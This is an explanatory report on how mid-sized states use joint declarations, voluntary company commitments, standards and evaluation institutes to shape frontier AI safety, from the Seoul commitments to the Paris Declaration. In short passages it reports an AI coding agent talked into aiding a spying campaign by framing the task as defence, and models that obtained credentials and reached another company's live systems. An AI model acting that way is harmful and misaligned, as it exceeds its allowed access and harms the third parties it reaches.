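# Joint declarations and shared standards on frontier AI safety by smaller and mid-sized states

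## Which states and which instruments are meant, and what would count as influence

Governments outside the United States and China use joint declarations and shared standards on frontier AI safety to try to influence how companies build, test and release the most capable AI models. The cases range from promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to the Paris Declaration, which six governments and a group of AI companies signed in November 2026. Most of the texts are not legally binding. Most of the companies are based in the United States or China, so the signing governments are trying to influence firms governed mainly by other countries' laws.

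### Frontier models and where they come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, translating and answering medical questions. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) treat frontier AI as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. The companies at Seoul used much the same wording. But there is still no agreed definition, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing views, including that the term is just hype.

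The vagueness matters when writing a rule, because the rule has to specify which systems it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses time, counting a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Another option is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for "frontier" ten times higher, at 10^26. A model between the two thresholds would carry extra duties in Europe but not count as frontier in California. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no numerical thresholds, noting that the boundary moves as the technology does.

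A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced. All five are American. Chinese developers include Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to The Next Web (2026), American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, say the two countries account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada also train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues, using outside estimates of the companies' compute as of July 2026, place both below the Californian threshold.

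### Why a state without a developer is still exposed

During training, developers determine much of what a model can do, and it has those abilities wherever it is used. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the images can appear in any country where the model is available.

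The same goes for attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators got Anthropic's coding agent to cooperate by presenting the task as defensive security work, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and humans had to check the agent's results because it made some of them up. Keeping American models from attackers would not remove the problem. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download. It completed a simulated break-in to a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

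A developer's own mistakes are a separate source of exposure. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was sealed, had obtained credentials and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the press description of models "gone rogue" and blame the people who lowered the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. On their reading, the failure lay in how the test was run, so a declaration's rule about when a model may go on sale would not have covered it.

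A state can also lose access to frontier models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski call every country except the United States and China a "dependent state", to varying degrees. They concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since ordinary security lapses still account for most successful intrusions.

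### The states

"Smaller and mid-sized states" here means every state other than the United States and China. This very wide label covers Germany and Japan as well as Singapore, Norway, Kenya and Sierra Leone. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Germany, Singapore, Norway, Kenya and Moldova among the first signatories of the Call, the statement that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026. Sierra Leone took part with Japan, Britain and Canada in the video meeting that produced the Paris Declaration that November, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), but it was not one of the six states that signed.

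Each of these countries has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it, but their means of doing so differ widely. Germany belongs to the European Union, which can fine developers. Japan has a large government procurement budget and an evaluation institute. Kenya has drafted a demanding AI bill but has not passed it. Schwab and colleagues scored jurisdictions on factors including economic weight, defence, computing resources and diplomacy, and gave Kenya 3.42 and France 8.15. Their sample was chosen from jurisdictions that already had some influence, and did not include Sierra Leone or Moldova.

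"Middle power" is a narrower term, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on which states qualify. Schwab and colleagues apply it to jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets, regional rule-makers or negotiators. In this report it means only mid-sized states with some diplomatic or economic weight, which includes Canada and South Korea but not Moldova. The report also covers the European Union because it makes law for its members, although it is not a state.

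### The instruments, from least to most binding

A *declaration* is a joint political text that creates no legal duty. It politically commits the governments that sign it, and companies only if they sign too. In the Call, the leaders ask for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", meaning tests before a developer releases a model, but the text does not make testing mandatory. The Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), pointed out that the Call sets no technical thresholds and creates no testing regime. A developer that ignores the Call faces no penalty. Companies did sign the Paris Declaration, but BetaKit, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reported that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

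A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company that no law enforces. The Seoul promises are voluntary commitments centred on safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules on which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they do when a model reaches them. The levels that trigger extra safeguards are called capability thresholds. Each promise binds only the company that made it, and the company can reinterpret or drop it. The consequences of a breach depend on who notices and who cares. A commitment's influence also depends on which companies sign it. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers never joined it.

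A *technical standard* is an agreed, written way of testing, measuring or managing a risk. It binds only those who choose to adopt it, unless a customer or regulator requires it, in which case a company that falls short may lose the contract or certificate. Japan's government, for instance, has put testing requirements into the check sheets it uses when buying generative AI, which makes them compulsory only for its suppliers. Under EU law, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published that standard in its Official Journal. Following a code of practice can help a company show compliance but does not give it that presumption. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet.

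Many of these texts, binding or not, have a more basic weakness. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of provisions on evaluation name a type of test but omit the benchmark, the threshold and the failure condition, so a company can run every listed test without anyone knowing what result would count as failure.

An *evaluation institute* is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks; many started out as "AI safety institutes". Ranking it this high is debatable, because most institutes cannot compel anyone to do anything. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If a company refuses, or ignores a finding, the institute can do little more than publish what it knows. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the eleven jurisdictions in the sample with an evaluation body, only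 the EU has one that can act on its results, the AI Office. An institute supplements a written standard with permanent staff who work directly with the model and can check a company's claims from outside. Such outside checking, whether of a company or a state, is called *verification*.

*Law that governs access to a market* binds every company that wants to do business there, regardless of where it is based or what it has signed. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The AI Office can supervise these providers and fine them. Even this law does not require an independent evaluator, meaning one that is neither the developer nor under its control.

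Laws of this kind are rare. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across their sample. Six sit in binding law, and two of the six reach the company that built the model: Article 55 and an article of South Korea's framework act on AI. (Their abstract credits only the EU with such a duty, so the Korean case is presumably a close call.)

Some critics think governments should focus on enforcing existing law. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could already hold developers to existing European law and laws against hacking. That depends on governments being willing to enforce those laws. Anton Leicht, the sceptic whose case Schwab and colleagues set out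 to examine, points to repeated delays in applying the AI Act and considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

### Four routes to a developer

A binding instrument does not necessarily change more than a non-binding one. A coalition of states could affect a developer by four routes, and a non-binding text may work through one of them even when a binding law goes unused.

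In the market route, a state imposes a legal duty and companies comply because they want its customers. This requires a large market, since a company can hold a model back from a small one. Whether the effect spreads beyond the territory is disputed, and Schwab and colleagues report both positions. EU data-protection law spread because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply, and offering a weaker version in other countries would then have saved them nothing. AI may be different, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra risk documents only for Europeans, which costs little. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Whether a given duty spreads therefore depends mainly on whether it applies to the model or only to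 the paperwork.

When influence comes through testing, a company accepts an outside test because it learns something useful, such as a weakness its own staff missed. This requires no law, and a small state with good testers could in principle do it as well as a large one. The state's influence is limited, however, because the company decides what to hand over and can stop cooperating.

Reputational pressure on a company comes from customers, employees, investors and journalists. A signed promise gives them something specific to hold the company to, so this pressure has much less effect on a company that never signed.

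The last route goes through the developer's home government, which has powers that no coalition has. The directive of June 2026, for example, took two leading models off the market worldwide at short notice. On this route, smaller states can only try to persuade Washington or Beijing to act. Leicht doubts that they will get far, because he thinks international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic imperative. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the video meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, as Arab 48 reported, but the United States did not sign it.

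### Telling influence from coincidence

A coalition has influenced a developer if the developer does something that it would not otherwise have done, or would have done later. Nobody can rerun the year without the declaration, so the evidence is always indirect. Four questions help, and they apply to every case from Seoul to Paris:

1. Did the conduct begin after the promise?
2. Was it already planned?
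3. Did companies that did not sign do the same?
4. Is there a rival cause?

A hypothetical company, Larch, signs a declaration on 1 March and promises to publish the results of its safety tests. On 1 April it publishes a forty-page test report on its new model, and the coalition's press office welcomes it.

Suppose Larch did not publish similar reports for its earlier models, so the timing fits. But the report dates the first tests to December, and in January Larch told customers to expect a report at launch, so it had planned the report before it made the promise. Two rivals that refused to sign published comparable reports the same spring, which suggests that something was pushing the whole industry. That may have been a law requiring such reports, which took effect in a large market in April. On these facts, the declaration deserves almost no credit.

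If the report also had a chapter by an independent evaluator, which the declaration asked for, that would be decent evidence that the declaration influenced the chapter. The January plan had no such chapter, the rivals' reports have none, and the new law doesn't require one. There would still be no evidence that the declaration influenced the other thirty-odd pages.

The questions can mislead in both directions. If Larch saw a draft of the declaration in November, the negotiations may have prompted its "earlier plan". Rivals that did not sign may have copied those that did, so similar conduct would not rule out influence. Influence is hardest to detect when a company was about to stop publishing but continued because it had promised to.

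Real chronologies are messier than Larch's. The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, listed what companies did just before the Call: Microsoft released a draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership on independent evaluation on 18 September, and OpenAI published safety proposals on 21 September, the day the Call came out. The Call cannot have caused any of this unless the companies knew its text in advance. Several developers had disclosed break-ins by their own models over the summer, and those disclosures could explain both the companies' announcements and the Call.

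## The Seoul commitments of 2024: what companies promised at a summit of states, and what they kept

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a frontier model at all if they could not keep its worst risks within bounds. They made these promises at a summit in Seoul co-chaired by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Enough time has passed to check much of what the companies did next. Seoul was the second of four such summits. Three times as many governments signed the joint text at the fourth summit as at the first, but it no longer mentioned frontier risk.

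### What the governments signed

| Summit | Signatories | Wording on frontier risk | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | A warning of "catastrophic" harm | None of the states at the summit |
| Seoul, leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Frontier developers have a "particular responsibility" | China |
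| Seoul, ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Two dangerous abilities, and a plan for shared thresholds | China, which took part |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | A mention of the earlier voluntary commitments | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund | None | No major AI power |

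*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The signatories, including China, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia, were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that act against their makers' intentions. But they committed to little. They resolved to study the risks together and to build their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate", and they encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans but set no deadlines.

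Six months later in Seoul, the leaders and the ministers signed separate texts, both included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' text was general, but the ministers were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley. They agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France.

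The British hosts' press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this plan as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. It also reports that Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the safety discussions, but China is not on the list of signatories. China had not signed the leaders' declaration either, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that it did sign in Paris the following year.

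The shared thresholds are missing from the Paris text, which is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and public-interest projects. The word "risks" occurs once in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), where it refers to the effect of AI on the integrity of information. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", using one of the weakest diplomatic terms for acknowledging a commitment.

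Washington and London both refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security institute, mentions wide speculation that the American side also disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. For the British government, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote to a fellow member of the House of Lords that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. But in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government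 disagreed with.

The United States and the United Kingdom returned a year later to endorse the New Delhi Declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", but it contains "voluntary" ten times. It comes closest to the subject of Bletchley in a remark that deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important. If Britain stayed out in Paris because the text had too little on national security, its reason for endorsing this one is unclear.

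The American signature is easier to explain. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, quoted the White House official Michael Kratsios at the summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." A government can hold that view and still sign the New Delhi text, which governs nothing. Perrigo thought the event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost for the host country alongside the declaration.

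Wider membership came with weaker wording on safety, at least between Seoul and New Delhi, but the lists of signatories suggest that it mostly didn't cause the weakening. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris. Most of the governments that had accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023 were therefore willing to sign a text without it fifteen months later, and nobody needed to weaken the wording for the newcomers. A larger group could also agree on more than a smaller one, as at Seoul, where 27 ministers went further than ten leaders had the day before.

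The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington look like better explanations. France wanted a summit about opportunity and India wanted one about development, and the American administration that had signed at Bletchley and Seoul had left office before the Paris summit. The number of signatories may still have mattered, because a host that wants ninety signatures, including those of Washington and Beijing, has a strong reason to leave out anything that either would refuse.

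### What the companies signed

The UK government announced the companies' separate text on the first day of the Seoul summit, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which lists the sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Six came from smaller and mid-sized states: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. By November 2025 there were twenty signatories, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

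Each company undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the time of the Paris summit. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Its core is a procedure of four steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
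2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
3. It explains how it will find and apply safeguards that keep the risk below the thresholds. These include protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who has them to run the model.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would be below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

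The companies also promised to make staff responsible for these commitments and give them resources, to report publicly on how they were carrying them out, and to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". The commitments also list good practices, such as adversarial testing by experts from inside and outside the company, rewards for people who report flaws, and public reports on what each model can and cannot do.

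Larch, the hypothetical company from the previous section, illustrates how much discretion the four steps leave to companies. Suppose Larch's threshold is a model that gives a novice "significant" help in producing a dangerous pathogen. Before release, its testers give volunteers a planning exercise with ten stages. The volunteers complete three stages without the model and six with it. Larch decides that this help is significant and adds a filter that blocks the relevant questions. In a second test, the volunteers complete four stages. Larch judges that one extra stage is not significant and releases the model.

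Larch has kept its promise, but it chose the threshold, the test and the meaning of "significant", and it judged its own results. A stricter company with the same results might have held the model back and also kept its promise. The sixteen companies accepted in their definitions that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not agree on who should assess this or on a common level of intolerable risk.

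States have a small role in the procedure, and it goes mostly to the United States rather than to Britain and South Korea, which had brought the companies together. The companies agreed to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", and to share with them some of the details withheld from the public. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for nine of the original signatories is the United States. An American company that chose not to count Britain and South Korea among its trusted actors had agreed to give them only what it published for everyone.

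Another gap is that the promise to protect model weights covers only unreleased ones, so it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. In its statement for the announcement, the Technology Innovation Institute repeated its commitment to open-source its language models, and Meta praised its own latest open release. Neither statement contradicts the commitments. But companies can't withdraw published weights if a danger emerges later, so those that publish them rely almost entirely on their judgement before release.

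The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, claimed that the commitments "ensure" transparency and accountability. Several experts who welcomed them in the same announcement were more careful. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, thought that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation. Hendrycks's expectation has held up fairly well. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), new laws increasingly build the companies' frameworks into their reporting requirements. The EU's code of practice is the most important case for smaller states.

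### Who published, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in 2024, before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the commitments as drawing on these examples. These three companies were largely promising to continue what they were already doing. OpenAI's representative welcomed the commitments at the time as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

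The other signatories are the better test of whether companies kept their promises. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, examined nine policies published since its earlier comparison, bringing the total to twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them by company and includes ten of the sixteen original signatories: the three early developers, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. It also lists Magic, a software start-up outside the original group.

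IBM and Samsung had also published documents, which METR described as similar and as a response to the Seoul commitments, but did not include among the twelve. Ten of the original sixteen companies delivered, or twelve if IBM and Samsung are included. The other four were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral's absence is awkward for France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

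The total hardly changed during the rest of 2025. Stelling and colleagues still found twelve frameworks to assess in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), published in November, likewise reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a qualifying framework. So nine months after the deadline, about 60 per cent of the signatories had kept the simplest and most checkable part of the promise.

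Three of the twelve companies published before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can't have prompted them. The timing is good evidence that the commitments prompted most of the others. Companies as different as a Korean search firm, an Emirati technology group and an American retailer published the same kind of document within months of promising to do so, several of them in the final days before the deadline. Some might have published anyway, since three leading competitors already had and European rules were on the way, but it seems unlikely that so many would have done so by the same February. No one has documented any penalty for the eight companies that published nothing.

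### Whether the frameworks mean anything

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, built a public tracker that graded each company's framework against the Seoul text. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* describes the group's criticisms, but also its finding that many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had specifically addressed the dangers that most worry safety researchers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own or deceive people. The group's director, Tyler Johnston, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and wanted the signatories to follow through. The tracker puts pressure on companies through their reputations, and even the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, mentions it in its account of the deadline in *The Annual AI Governance Report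 2025*.

METR looked for four elements that the early frameworks shared: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the weights, safeguards on the deployed model, and conditions under which the company would halt its plans to deploy. Checking for these elements is a useful way to tell whether a document is a safety framework at all, but a company can include all four and leave each one vague.

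Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined the content of the twelve frameworks in more detail, scoring them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. They concluded that the commitments were often so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

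A low mark for precision by the standards of a nuclear plant may partly reflect how new the science of AI is. Reactor engineers have decades of failure data, while AI developers still disagree about what to measure. The companies included this caveat in the Seoul text. But it doesn't excuse the last part of the finding, because a company that is uncertain about the size of a risk can still state clearly what it will do at a given test result.

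A company can also publish a good framework and not follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and argues for letting outsiders check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. The Seoul text does not require them. It has companies review their own internal governance and explain what role outsiders play in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders play no role.

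The best-known complaints concern particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card, a short report on a model's abilities and tests, only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate report because it was not a frontier model.

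The Seoul text makes both replies too easy to give. It commits companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but sets no date for the report on any given model, so Google could be late by any ordinary standard without missing a deadline. OpenAI's reply relies on the commitments applying only to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The developer alone decides whether its new model does, so although GPT-4.1 may well have fallen short of that line, nobody outside OpenAI had a say in the decision.

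xAI's case is simpler, because the company set its own date. It published a draft framework as the Paris summit opened and announced a revised version within three months. May 2025 came and went without one, and the final version appeared in August. It's a small lapse compared with publishing nothing, but it is also one of the few that an outsider could establish beyond argument, and only because xAI had named a period.

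### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

A second voluntary scheme, from the G7, is meant to make companies' self-reporting easier to compare. The G7 is a group of large industrial democracies made up of the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain and three EU members. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it drew up the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Seoul leaders promised to keep working to put the code into practice, and the British announcement named it as one of the foundations of the companies' commitments.

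In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions cover how a company identifies, evaluates and manages risks, how it secures its systems, what it reports publicly, and how it governs itself and handles incidents. They also cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and work of wider social benefit.

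Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part. Six were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The rest were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The group differed from the Seoul signatories. Japan's telecoms and electronics companies mostly use and adapt AI rather than compete at the frontier, and they probably joined largely because their government sponsored the code. Meta and xAI, which had both signed at Seoul, were not on the launch list.

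Every company answers the same questions in the questionnaire, which makes companies easier to compare than under the Seoul frameworks. But the questionnaire is weaker in the respect that matters most for severe risks, because it sets no level of danger at which a company has to stop. Companies only describe what they do, in their own words, so a company with poor practices can meet all the scheme's requirements by describing them honestly.

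By the New Delhi summit, the companies' promises had moved even further from severe risks. *The Big Picture*, an account of the meeting by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists the companies behind the "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" of 19 February 2026. Seven had signed at Seoul (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and four Indian developers joined them. They promised to better measure how people use AI in the economy and to better test models across languages and cultures. Both are worth having, especially for countries whose languages the models handle badly. But as Perrigo noted, the new commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

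### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Five days after the New Delhi commitments, one of the Seoul promises lost its most prominent backer, Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and was one of the models for the Seoul text, had committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its next models might be able to do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

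Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe than if the careful company had continued. In place of the pledge, it offered more disclosure through Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports on its models.

This argument is serious, but it would have been just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had competitors. Under the new condition, the pledge also lapses in a close race, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners and when people wanted the pledge to apply. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing and might do so without any pledge. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its February 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

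The title may be a little too sweeping, but Anthropic was not alone. OpenAI had written into its framework in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under these clauses, either company can cite a less careful rival as its reason for going ahead.

Anthropic gave up the part of its Seoul commitment that governments had advertised most, but it can claim to have followed the text. In paragraph IV, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below the threshold, with no exception for competition. Read alone, that promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's new policy. But near the top of the same document, the companies reserved the right to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", provided that they publicly explained the change and their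 reasons, which Anthropic did.

The British announcement had put that part in its opening lines, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the agreement established "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". In principle, a joint promise was a good answer to Anthropic's worry, because a company that stops loses less if its rivals have promised to stop too. But this works only if each company has some assurance that the others are keeping to their thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own thresholds, tested its own models and judged its own results, and no signatory had any way to check another.

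## The international network of evaluation institutes and its joint tests

Independently checking a developer's claims requires people who can test frontier models, and most governments employ only a few. Since 2024, nine countries and the European Union have pooled some of their testers in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Members ran three joint tests between October 2024 and July 2025 and finished written guidance for other testers a year later.

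The obvious reason for countries to pool their testing is cost. A test needs questions, software, computing time and people to read the answers, and a second country can reuse much of what the first has paid for. The need to test in many languages is a stronger reason, because money alone can't meet it. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Kiswahili, and a tester who doesn't read Kiswahili would miss this. Suitable people are scarce even within the Network. One person did the Farsi grading for the second joint test, and Australia borrowed researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

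Governments also need results they can compare. If institutes in London and Singapore publish different scores for the same model, its developer can quote the better one, and a minister can't tell whether the model or the test caused the difference.

### Ten members and a new name

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France is a member separately from the EU, and China is not a member.

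The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed a new name and mandate in San Diego in early December 2025, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

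Two of the strongest members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The British institute did so in 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* describes CAISI's new tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and tests of American and "adversary" systems. The Network's old name had probably become awkward for Washington, although the Network attributes the change only to a new focus on the science of evaluation. Australia, Canada and Singapore still have "safety" in their institutes' names.

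The Network lost no members when it changed its name, and its work had always been narrower than the old name suggested. According to the report on the first joint test, issued a year before the renaming, the exercise was about method and not about "novel or safety-oriented results".

The subject matter did shift, however. The second and third tests, both run under the Network's old name, checked whether models refuse to help with crime. The July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), mostly covers what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave. The Network says it chose this scope because new evaluators will probably start with simple automated tests, and that it may cover the other kinds later. This is plausible, so the narrower scope is only weak evidence that the Network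 has lost interest in safety.

### The first test: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They used three benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) and met weekly to discuss their work. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes) says that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model. This did not matter, because the institutes wanted to find out whether they would get the same result.

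The three institutes got different scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. All three showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore still got 89.9 per cent, while the final scores were 94.8 per cent for Britain and 96.4 per cent for the United States. The teams exchanged code, read each other's logs and traced the differences to the settings for how the software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write.

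A made-up problem shows how such settings can change a model's score even when its ability stays the same. Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of pencils at $4 each, and the answer key lists 48. The model works through the sum and finishes with "The school pays $48.00." One institute's program removes the dollar sign and the decimals, finds 48 and marks the answer right. Another compares "$48.00" with "48" character by character and marks it wrong. A third institute's program stops the model after a fixed length, halfway through its working, so it finds no answer and gives no credit.

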